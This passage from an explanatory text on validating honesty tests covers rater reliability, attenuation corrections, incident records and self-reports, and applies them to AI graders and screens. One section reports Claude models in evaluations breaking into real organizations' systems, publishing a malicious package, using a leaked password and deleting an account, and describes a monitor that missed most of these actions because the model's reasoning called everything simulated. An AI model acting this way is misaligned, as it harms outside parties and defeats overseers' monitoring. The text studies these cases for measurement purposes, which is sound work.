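Most of the small remainder came from the raters' positions, since bosses share a point of view to some extent. The share attributed to performance is well below .52, probably in part because Scullen and colleagues studied managers, on whom raters agree less, and included raters other than supervisors. Even so, more than half of the variation in managers' ratings reflected the individual rater rather than the manager.

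The simplest remedy is to average several raters. If one rater's reliability is *r*, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is:

*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

When *r* is .52, averaging the ratings of two supervisors gives a reliability of .68, and averaging three gives .76. A chain with one supervisor per shop can't average ratings this way, and a clerk with a lenient supervisor will look better than an identical clerk with a stricter one. Subtracting each supervisor's average rating removes the leniency, but it also removes any real difference in average honesty between the shops.

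### The correction for attenuation

A validator who cannot get better ratings can estimate what better ratings would have shown. Random error in the criterion measure weakens, or attenuates, its correlation with the test. The correction for attenuation reverses this:

corrected coefficient = observed coefficient / √(reliability of the criterion measure)

Correcting for error in the ratings raises an observed coefficient of .20 to .28 if their reliability is .52, and to .25 if it is .65. Psychologists usually correct for error in the criterion but not in the test, because employers must make decisions with the test as it is. They also use interrater reliability rather than the consistency of a single rater. Viswesvaran and colleagues found that raters always agreed with themselves more than with one another, so a correction based on self-agreement would be too small.

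Murphy and DeShon, in *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings* (2000), objected that the interrater correlation does not belong in the formula. Supervisors differ systematically in what they observe, what else they have heard and what they value, and none of this is random error. The correlation between their ratings may therefore overstate or understate reliability. For example, if one supervisor watches a clerk at the till and another watches him in the stockroom, they may disagree because he really does perform differently in the two places.

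Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones (2000), in *Reliability is not validity and validity is not reliability*, replied that this confuses reliability, which is how consistent the ratings are, with validity, which is whether they reflect performance. They thought Murphy and DeShon's position, if correct, would leave psychology with no usable model of measurement. Murphy and DeShon's rejoinder, *Progress in psychometrics*, again recommended generalizability theory, which estimates separately how much of the variance in ratings comes from the employee, the rater and other sources. Schmidt and colleagues are right that reliability and validity are distinct, but a reader who sees only a corrected coefficient can easily mistake an answer about reliability for one about validity.

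LeBreton, Scherer and James (2014), in *Corrections for Criterion Reliability in Validity Generalization*, made a different argument against the practice. Earlier research had suggested that a single test could account for at most about 16 percent of the variance in job performance, while many newer studies reported between 16 and 36 percent. LeBreton and colleagues attributed much of this increase to researchers correcting with very low reliabilities. To show the problem, they corrected several predictors at once and then combined them. In an invented example, three uncorrelated tests that each correlate .40 with supervisors' ratings together account for 48 percent of the variance in those ratings. After correction with a reliability of .52, they account for 92 percent of the variance in performance, a figure few people with hiring experience would believe.

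A more recent proposal would produce still larger numbers. Foster, Steel and colleagues (2024), in *Selection tests work better than we think they do*, point out that no test taken before hiring can predict the quirks of a supervisor the applicant has not yet met. They would judge a test only against the part of the variance in ratings that is due to the employee, which they put at roughly 25 percent. A coefficient of .20 accounts for 4 percent of the total variance, and therefore for 16 percent of the part due to the employee. *Operational validity/correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness* rejects this in favor of the usual corrected coefficient, and objects to squaring correlations to compare them. The two methods are closer than the argument suggests, because dividing the squared coefficient by .25 gives the same result as correcting the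 coefficient with a reliability of .25 and then squaring it.

The disagreement is thus largely about how much of a rating to count as performance. The choice can double the reported validity of the same test:

| Share of the rating counted as performance | An observed .20 becomes |
|---|---|
| .65, from the 2024 meta-analysis | .25 |
| .52, from the 1996 meta-analysis | .28 |
| .45, for administrative ratings | .30 |
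| .25, Foster and colleagues' estimate | .40 |

None of these figures accounts for a bias that supervisors share. Foster and colleagues note that if supervisors are all prejudiced against the same group, their agreement rises. The formula then counts the prejudice as part of performance.

Suppose, with invented figures, that clerks' honesty accounts for 26 percent of the variance in the chain's ratings, their reputation in the staff room for another 26 percent, and the individual supervisor for the remaining 48 percent. Reputation is unrelated to honesty, but all the supervisors have heard the same stories, so the interrater reliability is .52. Test C correlates .39 with honesty and zero with reputation, and the reverse is true of Test D. Both tests have an observed coefficient of .20 (.39 × √.26). Correcting for interrater unreliability raises both coefficients to .28, although the tests'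 actual correlations with honesty are .39 for Test C and zero for Test D.

The formula also doesn't correct for deficiency. The corrected coefficient estimates how well the test would predict the average opinion of an unlimited number of similar supervisors. If they all work on the shop floor, none of them will see what happens in the stockroom. A validator should report the observed coefficient first, then the corrected one with the reliability used, preferably measured in the same job, and should not present either coefficient as the test's correlation with honesty.

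### Language models as graders

Developers cannot hire enough people to read everything their models write, so they increasingly use other models to read it. In an automated behavioral audit, such as one run with Anthropic's Petri, one model plays the user and simulates the environment, the model under test responds, and an AI grader scores the transcript. These scores are ratings, and a validator should treat them with the same suspicion as a supervisor's ratings.

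Unlike a supervisor, an AI grader can read ten thousand transcripts in full, soon after the conduct took place, and apply the same written rubric to each. But it can judge only what the transcripts contain. Suppose the software company's billing agent reports that all tests passed. If the transcript includes the test log, the grader can check the report against it. If the transcript includes only the agent's messages, the grader, like a supervisor who never enters the stockroom, cannot tell a true report from a false one.

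A grader may also show a halo effect, giving a good honesty score to an agent that writes courteously and admits small mistakes but conceals a large one. An overall score for "concerning behavior" also requires the grader to weigh a lie against, say, a reckless deletion, and two graders may differ in their weighting, as Rotundo and Sackett's managers did. The remedies for human ratings are worth trying here. The rubric should require the grader to quote each false or misleading statement, identify the evidence that contradicts it, count such statements, and score each kind of conduct separately.

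Running one grader twice measures only its consistency with itself, which can be high even if it makes the same mistakes both times. A second grader from the same developer may not be independent either, since both may have learned from similar data and feedback. Suppose three graders each miss 20 percent of deceptive transcripts. If their misses are independent, a majority vote misses about 10 percent. If they all miss the same transcripts, the vote still misses 20 percent, and their perfect agreement about those transcripts will make the validator more confident. The correction for attenuation would not fix this, because it adjusts only for disagreement.

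A grader may also favor writing that resembles its own, which matters most when a developer uses one of its models to grade another. Comparing average scores won't reveal this, because one model may really behave better than the other. The validator needs to have graders from different families score the same transcripts. In this invented example, each entry is the percentage of transcripts marked as deceptive:

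| Graded by | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| A grader from X's family | 8% | 20% |
| A grader from Y's family | 15% | 13% |
| People | 15% | 20% |

If each model wrote half of the transcripts, both AI graders mark 14 percent of them as deceptive, so neither looks stricter. But each grader marks 7 percentage points fewer of its own relative's transcripts as deceptive than people do, so the graders disagree about which model is more honest. Averaging the two graders gives 11.5 percent for X and 16.5 percent for Y. Both figures are too low, but the difference of 5 points matches the people's. It matches only because both graders favor their own relatives equally.

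If the company uses the same AI grader to score its disposition screen and the agent's later conduct, any quirk of the grader affects both sets of scores, a problem that seldom arises with supervisors. A grader that scores cautious phrasing as honesty will give cautious agents high marks on both, raising the validity coefficient even if those agents deceive as often as others. The company should use an unrelated grader for the criterion, and preferably some evidence that does not depend on graders.

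### Checking an AI grader

Blind grading is the easiest precaution. Before the grader sees a transcript, the validator should remove the model's name and version, its score on the screening test, and anything that identifies the experimental condition. The grader may still recognize the model by its style, so the validator can ask it to guess which model wrote each transcript. If it guesses better than chance, the blinding has failed, and the validator should compare its scores with those of graders from other model families.

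People should score a sample independently, without seeing the AI grader's marks. The percentage of transcripts on which they agree with it is a poor summary when deception is rare. If 20 transcripts in 1,000 are deceptive, a grader that never marks anything agrees with accurate human judges 98 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

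κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the grader that marks nothing as deceptive, chance agreement is also 98 percent, so kappa is zero. Kappa is still less informative than the number of deceptive transcripts the grader caught and the number of honest ones it wrongly marked.

The human sample must include transcripts that the grader passed, because any deceptive ones it missed are among them. Suppose the grader reads 10,000 transcripts and marks 200 as deceptive, and people confirm 150 of those. The grader appears to be right about three-quarters of the transcripts it marks. People then read a random 500 of the 9,800 it passed and find 5 deceptive ones, or 1 percent. That rate implies about 98 misses in all, so the grader caught roughly 150 of 248 deceptive transcripts, or 60 percent. Because this estimate rests on only 5 cases, the true figure could plausibly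 be anywhere from 40 to 82 percent. A developer that wants a narrower range has to pay people to read more of the passed transcripts.

Human judges also make mistakes, so at least two should score each transcript in the sample, and the validator should report how often they disagreed before discussing their scores. The judges may also miss the same lies as the AI grader, particularly when detecting a lie requires checking a long log.

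Seeded transcripts, in which the validator has planted the deception and so already knows the answer, can reveal such shared misses. The most informative ones come in matched pairs. The company could take a transcript in which the billing agent truthfully reports that all tests passed, and make a copy in which the log shows two failures, so that the same report is now false. A grader that checks reports against logs will score the two versions differently, while one that relies on tone will not. The company can also rewrite the agent's messages to be curt or charming without changing what it did, which should leave the honesty score unchanged.

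Seeded transcripts should be mixed into the grader's ordinary work, unlabeled and in small numbers, so that the grader has no reason to treat them differently. They test a grader only on the deceptions their writers thought of, so a grader that catches every altered log may still miss an agent that chose to run only tests that would pass.

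## Recorded incidents

A list of incidents looks like firmer evidence than a supervisor's rating. The retail chain's dismissal list gives names, dates and sums of money, and it has no column for likeability. But before a theft appears on it, the clerk must have had an opportunity to steal, somebody must have noticed the loss and traced it to the clerk, that person must have reported it, and a manager must have classified it as theft rather than as a miscount at the till. The expected number of entries is therefore a product:

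recorded incidents = opportunities × rate of misconduct × share detected × share of those reported × share of those classified as misconduct

An honesty test should predict only the rate of misconduct. If the chain's staff spot one thief in five and report half of those they spot, and managers record half of the reports as theft, the list of recorded thefts will include 5 percent of the thieves, which makes it a deficient criterion. It is also contaminated if opportunity, detection, reporting or classification differs from clerk to clerk, because it then ranks clerks partly by where they worked and who was watching them.

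### Detected theft

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), an agency that advised the US Congress, reviewed the evidence for integrity tests in *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990). In some of the studies, it was unclear whether the behavior measured was theft. One study treated differences in how much money Salvation Army bell ringers collected as evidence of stealing, though some volunteers may have stood where passersby gave less. Another counted mishandling cash as stealing, though some of the employees may only have been careless. The measured rate of theft also depends on how broadly it is defined. In a survey OTA cites, 35 percent of retail workers admitted some kind of theft, but 29 percent admitted misusing the staff discount and fewer than 7 percent admitted taking merchandise.

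OTA found five studies, all conducted by test publishers, in which employers hired people regardless of their test scores and the researchers later counted those caught stealing or doing something similar. The employers caught between 2.4 and 9.8 percent of the people they hired. In the largest study, of 3,790 employees, the employer dismissed 91 for dishonesty, of whom 75 had failed the test (3.4 percent of all who failed) and 16 had passed (1.0 percent of all who passed).

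Although the ratio is more than three to one, the correlation between failing the test and being on the list is only 0.08. Even if all 91 people on the list had failed, it would have been 0.13, because more than 2,000 people with clean records also failed. When an employer catches so few people, the correlation will be small however good the test is.

The dispute over these studies was mostly about the 2,145 employees who failed the test but were not caught stealing. If they were all honest, the test had wrongly failed 58 percent of the honest workforce. Test publishers replied that an unknown number of them were really thieves, which is possible, but the 1,554 who passed and had clean records may include thieves too. The dismissal records could not settle the matter because they don't show what those 2,145 people did. OTA concluded that the research neither clearly supported nor clearly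 dismissed the claim that the tests predict dishonesty. Jones, Arnold and Harris (1990), in *Integrity Testing*, objected that OTA's paper might mislead businesses and legislators about the tests' proper role.

### Who gets caught

OTA pointed out that undetected theft doesn't always bias a correlation in the same direction. If the thieves who escape detection score the same on the test as those the employer catches, the observed correlation will be too low. If test scores are related to skill at evading detection, the correlation may be too low, too high or correct by accident.

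An invented example shows how far it can move. Of 10,000 employees, 2,000 steal. The test flags 60 percent of the thieves and 30 percent of everyone else, which gives a correlation of 0.25 between the test and actual theft. The chain catches 100 thieves, or 5 percent. What the chain sees depends on which 100:

| How the chain catches thieves | Flagged thieves caught | Unflagged thieves caught | Correlation with the list |
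|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 60 of 1,200 | 40 of 800 | 0.05 |
| Flagged thieves hide their thefts better | 24 of 1,200 | 76 of 800 | −0.03 |
| Managers watch flagged employees more closely | 96 of 1,200 | 4 of 800 | 0.13 |

In the middle row the chain catches 2 percent of flagged thieves and 9.5 percent of unflagged ones. This could happen if the test is good at identifying calculating people, who steal carefully, but poor at identifying impulsive ones. The chain would conclude that the test is useless or slightly worse than useless, even though it flags the thieves the chain most needs to know about. In this example the correlation turns negative once the chain catches unflagged thieves more than about 2.7 times as often as flagged ones.

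If the chain knew that it caught a random 5 percent of thieves, it could multiply the observed coefficient by about 5 to recover the true 0.25. But when detection isn't random, the same correction makes the error larger, turning the −0.03 (−0.025 before rounding) into −0.125.

Watching flagged employees more closely can make even a worthless test look valid. Suppose a test flags 36 percent of thieves and 36 percent of everyone else. If managers watch the flagged employees and catch 72 of the 720 thieves among them, but only 28 of the 1,280 thieves who were not flagged, the test's correlation with the list of employees caught is about 0.08, higher than the real test achieved with random detection. Managers should therefore not see the scores until the study is over. OTA found that few studies of broader misconduct had reported whether managers knew the scores.

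A better plan is to spend the same effort on fewer people. The chain could choose 1,000 employees at random, count their stock and tills often enough to catch half of the 200 thieves among them, and leave the rest of the workforce out of the study. It would again catch 100 thieves, but the correlation would rise from 0.05 to 0.17. The audit still has to be equally likely to catch careful and careless thieves, so it should use methods that don't depend on suspicion, such as unannounced counts.

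### Complaints and arrests

Police officers usually work out of their supervisors' sight, so departments rely on civilians to report misconduct. Rozema and Schanzenbach (2019), in *Good Cop, Bad Cop*, studied more than 50,000 civilian allegations against officers in Chicago. Investigators had upheld only 2.4 percent of them. They had dismissed about 55 percent because the complainant did not swear an affidavit, which carries a risk of prosecution for perjury. A researcher who validated a test for police recruits against only the upheld allegations, because only those were proven, would discard nearly all the allegations.

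Rozema and Schanzenbach asked whether the unproven allegations were informative. They compared each officer with others working in the same district at the same time, to address the usual objection that busy officers in rough districts attract complaints by doing their jobs. They also pulled each estimate toward the average, by more when the officer's record was less reliable, so that one bad month wouldn't mark someone as a problem. For officers who had changed districts, allegations from other periods predicted how many complaints they would draw in the new district, compared with its average, so the measure reflected more than the old assignment. Officers with many civilian allegations also had more complaints from supervisors and more trouble off duty, neither of which comes from making a lot of arrests.

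"Good Cop, Bad Cop" used civil rights lawsuits against Chicago police officers, especially those that ended in a payout, to measure serious misconduct. Lawyers who are paid only if they win avoid weak cases, and the law shields officers from many suits, so the cases that succeed tend to be serious. Among the 80 percent of officers with the lowest allegation scores, the scores had no relation to later lawsuits. The risk rose steeply in the worst 5 percent, and the worst 1 percent generated almost five times the number of payouts. Allegations without an affidavit predicted lawsuits as well as those with one, so requiring affidavits in Chicago discarded evidence without making the remaining allegations more accurate.

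Lawsuits cover only the incidents that somebody chose to pursue, and a resident who distrusts officials may neither complain nor sue. Complaints and lawsuits could therefore agree partly because both leave out the same victims. Their relationship is also flat for most officers and steep for the rest, so a correlation coefficient would describe it badly by averaging the two patterns.

An entry in the record can also change later conduct. Rozema and Schanzenbach (2023) found in *Does Discipline Decrease Police Misconduct?* that officers misbehaved less after investigators upheld an allegation against them. They found no evidence that desk duty or reduced effort explained this. If a department disciplines the recruits whom a test identified as risky, and they improve, the test's predictions about them will appear wrong.

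The distortion in arrest data comes largely from where the offense occurs. Courts use risk assessment instruments to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, but researchers usually check them against new arrests. Many have preferred arrests for violent crimes because they believed police have little discretion over those. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested this belief with police reports from 16 US states on nearly 3.5 million violent incidents, each with one victim and one offender. On average across the states, police made an arrest in 73 percent of murders, 63 percent of aggravated assaults, 35 percent of robberies and 29 percent of rapes. For simple assault, the rate was 26 percent in Memphis and 54 percent in and around Nashville.

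A man who commits an assault in Nashville is thus about twice as likely to have an arrest on his record as a man who does the same in Memphis. An instrument that added risk points for everyone in Nashville would predict arrests better without improving its prediction of violence. Police arrested 57 percent of white offenders and 43 percent of Black offenders for simple assault, but the rates for the two groups were similar within Memphis and within Nashville. Much of the racial difference arose because Memphis, where the arrest rate was low, accounted for about half of all reported simple assaults by Black offenders in Tennessee, compared with 5 percent of those by white offenders.

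Some of the spread may reflect differences in reporting, since Fogliato and colleagues could not rule out that some agencies leave out incidents that end without an arrest. The figures also cover only crimes known to the police, so the share of all violent acts that lead to arrest is probably lower everywhere.

### People who leave no record

An applicant whom the chain rejects never works a shift, so the chain never learns whether it was right. If it hired by test score, the people it can study all scored fairly well, and a narrow range of scores lowers the correlation. Psychologists call this range restriction. If *r* is the correlation among all applicants and *u* is the standard deviation of scores among those hired divided by the standard deviation among all applicants, then

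correlation among those hired = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

When scores follow a bell curve and the chain hires the better half, *u* is about 0.60, and a correlation of 0.25 shrinks to 0.15. An investigator can run the formula backward to estimate the 0.25 from the 0.15. This is legitimate if the chain hired on the test score alone and the relationship between scores and conduct is a straight line with even scatter around it. The Army Air Forces did not need the formula for their 1,311 trainees, nor did the five employers in OTA's review, because they all took people regardless of their scores.

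Most employers also go by impressions that nobody writes down. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes the same difficulty in bail decisions. We learn whether a defendant would return to court only if the judge releases him, and the judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that isn't in the file. The released defendants are therefore not a fair sample of all defendants, even of those with identical files.

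This can erase a test's observed validity. Suppose the 10,000 people in the theft example are applicants. The test flags 3,600 of them, and a third of those would steal if hired, compared with one in eight of the others. The chain hires all 6,400 unflagged applicants, along with 800 flagged ones whom an unusually shrewd interviewer judges trustworthy. Of those 800, only 100 steal, which is also one in eight. The chain will therefore find no relationship between the test and theft among the people it hired. The range restriction formula can't recover the relationship, because it leaves a correlation of zero unchanged.

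*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes newer statistical methods for such data, but if an employer never hires a certain kind of applicant, no method can estimate their conduct without making an assumption. The direct remedy is to hire a small random sample of low scorers. If the chain hired 100 randomly chosen flagged applicants, it would expect about 33 of them to steal. This would be expensive but tolerable, and the chain would learn how the applicants it normally rejects behave on the job.

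AI developers face an acute selective labels problem, because the main use of a disposition screen is to decide which models to withhold. The Milwaukee Sun reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had canceled the planned October 2026 release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed the model had fallen short on safety. Canceling the release may well have been right, but the model will leave no record of conduct in public use, so nobody can compare the failed tests with what it would have done there. A study limited to released models would include only those that passed. If a developer retrains a failed model and then releases it, the conduct on record is that of the retrained version. Restricted use by the developer's own staff could provide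 a partial record, but it would cover fewer kinds of task, under closer supervision.

### Records of AI conduct

An investigator who wants a record of misconduct by released models can draw on public incident databases, developers' monitoring, and the reports that some laws require.

| Record | What enters it | Exposure behind the count | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public incident database | Harms that somebody noticed, linked to AI and submitted | Usually unknown | Failed attempts, private harms, harms nobody traced to a model |
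| Developer's monitoring | Sessions that software or staff flagged | Sessions are countable, opportunities much less so | Conduct the monitor misjudges, copies running outside the developer's control |
| Legally required reports | Events the developer detected and judged serious enough | Usually absent | Minor misconduct, and anything the developer failed to detect |

Public incident databases tend to have more entries for models that are popular or that interest journalists, so a widely used model can have the most entries and the lowest rate of incidents per use. The databases also tend to mix a model's own conduct with people's misuse of it. For example, an entry about a fraudster who used a model to write letters to his victims records real harm, but it is mostly evidence about the fraudster.

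Developers' own records can have the same fault. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies of people who tried to use its Claude models for cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and other harms between December 2025 and August 2026. Such cases could help validate a test of whether a model assists criminals if the developer also counted the requests the model refused. They provide little evidence about what a model does on its own initiative.

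Mandatory reporting gives developers a reason to disclose incidents, but it can penalize those who look for them carefully. Suppose two developers' models each commit 200 reportable acts in a year. One developer detects half of them and reports 100, while the other detects one in twenty and reports 10. A regulator who ranked the models by number of reports would rank the first as worse, even if it had committed slightly fewer acts than the second. A usable report would state how many sessions the developer examined, by what method, and what share of planted test cases that method caught.

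### The intrusions Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. In September Anthropic added a fourth case and published a much fuller assessment. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve hidden text. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. They were running without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, so the incidents show the conduct of the models rather than of the products Anthropic sells.

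Anthropic was slow to detect the fourth intrusion, which dates from January 2026. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access, and the intrusion was in that set. Staff came across it in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. They found nothing else as serious, which is reassuring, although a Claude model was again judging the conduct of Claude models.

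The company also changed its classification of the cases. In July it called them closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly described the internet as a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way toward whatever let them continue. It regretted making strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model wrote. A validator who coded the cases in July would have recorded no misalignment in any of them. The number of cases also depends on whether one counts incidents or runs. There were four incidents but seven runs, because one incident consisted of four separate runs.

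In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database. When Anthropic replayed the transcript with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

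This case can serve as a criterion for tests of recklessness. Anthropic's own tests did badly against it, since its pre-release audits gave no warning of misconduct this severe. The case also shows that a fault can affect whether it is detected. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 percent. A log kept by that monitor would have omitted the worst offender and included milder ones, much as the chain's list omitted its careful thieves. However, Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to conceal anything.

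Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. It assumed that it had permission, downloaded user records and deleted an account. In replays, hints that the company was real made no difference, but a notice prohibiting access cut the share of runs in which the model touched the site from about 69 to 23 percent. The case is therefore relevant to testing whether a model checks its authorization. It provides little evidence about honesty, and the model would have passed a test that measured only whether it could tell real targets from fake ones.

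An unreleased research model investigated whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, attacked other systems, and stopped when it realized its mistake. When Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again only about 5 percent of the time. A validator who scored only the original run, which looks like the best conduct of the four, would have credited the model with restraint it rarely shows.

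In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but another misconfiguration prevented it from quitting, and it eventually broke into a third party's machine. The incident could help check a test of how models behave when a task is impossible, but it can't validate a screen given to the released Opus 4.6, because later training may have changed the model's conduct.

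Anthropic has since built a simulated exercise that reproduces the main features of these cases. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. The designers already knew about Mythos 5's real intrusion, so its high score doesn't count as a successful prediction. The other scores fit the record less well. Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company, scored 22 percent, while Opus 4.8, which has no intrusion on the list, scored 39 percent.

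The exercise may be a poor predictor, or Opus 4.8 may never have had an open connection and an unsolvable task at the same time. To find out, Anthropic would have to search its transcripts for every run in which a model could reach the real internet during such an exercise, and count the runs in which the model stayed within bounds. It could then calculate an intrusion rate for each model, including those with no intrusions, and compare the rates with scores from tests designed before anyone knew about the incidents. The comparison would be fair only for models given similar exercises. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes new monitors that halt a run when a model probes the boundary of its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Later models will therefore have fewer chances to complete an intrusion, so their counts would have to include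 the attempts that the monitors stopped.

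## Admissions and self-reports

A clerk who steals from the stockroom knows about it even if nobody else does. If the retail chain's records include only a twentieth of its thieves, the obvious way to learn about the others is to ask them. Much of the research on counterproductive work behavior uses questionnaires that ask employees how often they have taken merchandise, falsified a time card or insulted a colleague.

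Employees admit to more misconduct than their supervisors and coworkers report about them, which suggests that other people see only some of it. The two kinds of report correlate moderately to strongly and have mostly similar relationships with other measures. For most research, admissions are a better criterion than skeptics expected. But an integrity test is also a questionnaire about honesty, so checking it against admissions means comparing two sets of answers from the same people.

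### Willingness to admit

Overt integrity tests ask openly about dishonesty. Some count answers about the applicant's past thefts toward the score, while others leave those answers out of the score and use them as the criterion. Suppose two applicants have each once taken a little from an employer. One agrees on the first page that most people would do this, and admits on the next page that she has. The other denies both. Their answers on the two pages correlate only because one applicant is franker than the other. Psychologists call this shared method variance, meaning correlation that comes from how the investigator collected two measures rather than from what they are supposed to measure.

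An invented example shows how frankness can make a worthless test appear valid. Of a chain's 1,000 clerks, 400 steal. Half of the thieves and half of the honest clerks are frank, and the rest are guarded. On the test, clerks report whether they have ever been tempted to take something. It flags 60 percent of the frank clerks and 20 percent of the guarded ones, so it flags 40 percent of both the thieves and the honest clerks and can't distinguish between them. When the chain later asks about theft, the 200 frank thieves admit it and everyone else denies it. The test flagged 60 percent of those who admit theft and 35 percent of those who don't, and its correlation with admissions is .20.

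The same admissions would make a perfect test look worse than it is. A test that flagged all 400 thieves and nobody else would correlate only .61 with admissions, because half of the thieves would deny stealing.

If the chain audits a random sample of clerks, it can check whether the test and the self-reports both reflect willingness to admit theft. To do this, it asks the clerks about theft before they know the audit results, then looks only at those the audit caught. In the example, 75 percent of the thieves flagged by the worthless test admit stealing, compared with 33 percent of those it didn't flag. Since all of them stole, such a difference would mean that the test is related to frankness, or at least to something that affects admission.

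### Two meta-analyses

The two largest reviews of integrity tests both found higher validity against admissions than against other evidence of misconduct. For *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests*, a 1992 technical report on an analysis they published the following year, Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt tried to include every existing result. They contacted the publishers and developers of all 43 tests known to be in use in the United States and accepted unpublished reports and even computer printouts. This gave them 665 validity coefficients, 443 of them for misconduct. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, the 2012 meta-analysis of 104 studies, was more selective. It included only studies that followed professional standards for validating tests and showed how well a scale specific to integrity predicted individuals' work behavior.

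| Criterion | Ones and colleagues, 1992 | *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| All misconduct | .47 | .32 |
| Admissions | .58 | .42 |
| Employee records | .32, combined with other people's reports | .15 |
| Other people's reports | (included above) | .11 |
| Job performance | .34 | .15 |

These coefficients were corrected in different ways. Ones and colleagues corrected for range restriction and for unreliability in the criterion, using an average reliability of .69 for misconduct. Together, these corrections would raise an observed coefficient of .20 to about .29. The main 2012 figures are corrected only for unreliability, which would raise .20 to about .25. Adding the 1992 correction for range restriction to the 2012 figure of .32 for all misconduct would still leave it below .40, compared with .47 in the earlier review.

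The difference between .42 for admissions and .15 for records does not reflect shared method variance alone, because employers' records miss so much theft that even a very good test would correlate weakly with them. The studies also differed in timing. Those that used admissions were mostly concurrent, meaning that they collected the criterion at about the same time as the test, whereas predictive studies collect it later. When Ones and colleagues divided the studies by every characteristic at once, all the remaining admissions studies were concurrent. The .58 for those studies may therefore be high because admissions reveal hidden misconduct, because frank people are frank on both questionnaires, or because people answered both in much the same circumstances.

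One result suggests that frankness is part of the explanation. Overt tests correlated .46 with applicants' admissions of broad misconduct and .99 with employees'. Taken literally, the second figure means that the tests and the admissions would rank employees in almost exactly the same order without range restriction or random error in the admissions. It is hard to believe that any questionnaire predicts conduct that well. Ones and colleagues thought that the correlation was lower for applicants because they are less willing to admit misconduct. They treated the admissions results as evidence about what the tests measure rather than as estimates of how well the tests would work in hiring. They also pointed out that nobody had shown external records to be the more valid criterion, and noted that admissions had correlated about .50 with actual behavior in research on juvenile delinquency.

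The most relevant studies for an employer tested applicants and later collected evidence other than admissions. From these studies, Ones and colleagues estimated a validity of .39 for overt tests against broad misconduct, and .29 for personality-based tests, which ask about traits such as dependability instead of about dishonesty. The estimate for overt tests against theft alone was only .13. They had no data on the reliability of theft records, but calculated that assuming a reliability even as low as .30 would raise this estimate to just .20. An employer therefore has reason to be wary of a vendor who quotes the figure for broad misconduct to sell a test for catching thieves.

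### The published replies

The 2012 meta-analysis drew two critical comments in the same journal. Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (2012), in *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well*, objected that it covered only part of the available evidence, counted some scales that were not integrity tests, and mishandled range restriction. They also criticized it for not dividing the studies by several characteristics at once, as they had done in their own work. Without that division, a reader can't tell whether using admissions raises the validity or whether the studies that use them differ in other ways that could explain it.

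Harris, Jones and colleagues (2012), in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"*, took the meta-analysis's results as confirmation that the tests are meaningfully related to misconduct, and blamed its limited scope for its more cautious conclusions. Publishers had a particular interest in the dispute, since their studies had given an average validity of .27 when the criterion was job performance, compared with .12 for other researchers' studies. Ones and colleagues replied that such a gap does not establish bias, because other explanations are possible, even likely.

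Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) defended their meta-analysis in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency*. Only about 30 percent of the studies they could obtain from the earlier review had met their standards. Some types of study they had excluded gave suspiciously high results, including corrected validities of up to .80 when the criterion involved a polygraph. They maintained that the decisions their critics disputed made little or no difference to the results.

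The journal also published *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, by two psychologists who had written neither meta-analysis. Sackett and Schmitt (2012) compared the two reviews on predictive studies of applicants that did not rely on self-reports. They concluded that neither the exclusion rules nor the statistical corrections were likely to explain the disagreement. No one could identify the cause because neither team had documented all of its coefficients in enough detail. The size of the validity remains unsettled, but both reviews found that it was positive and depended heavily on the criterion. A validator should report results for admissions and for other evidence separately, since an average of the two will depend mostly on how many studies of each kind there are.

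### Confessions that depend on the test

Polygraph examiners face a similar problem, because they often learn who was guilty from a confession. A confession looks like stronger evidence than a questionnaire, since people seldom admit to crimes they didn't commit. But Iacono (2001), in *Forensic "Lie Detection"*, objected that in most field studies the confession depends on the polygraph result. The police usually use the polygraph when they have little other evidence. They interrogate the suspect who fails, and he may then confess.

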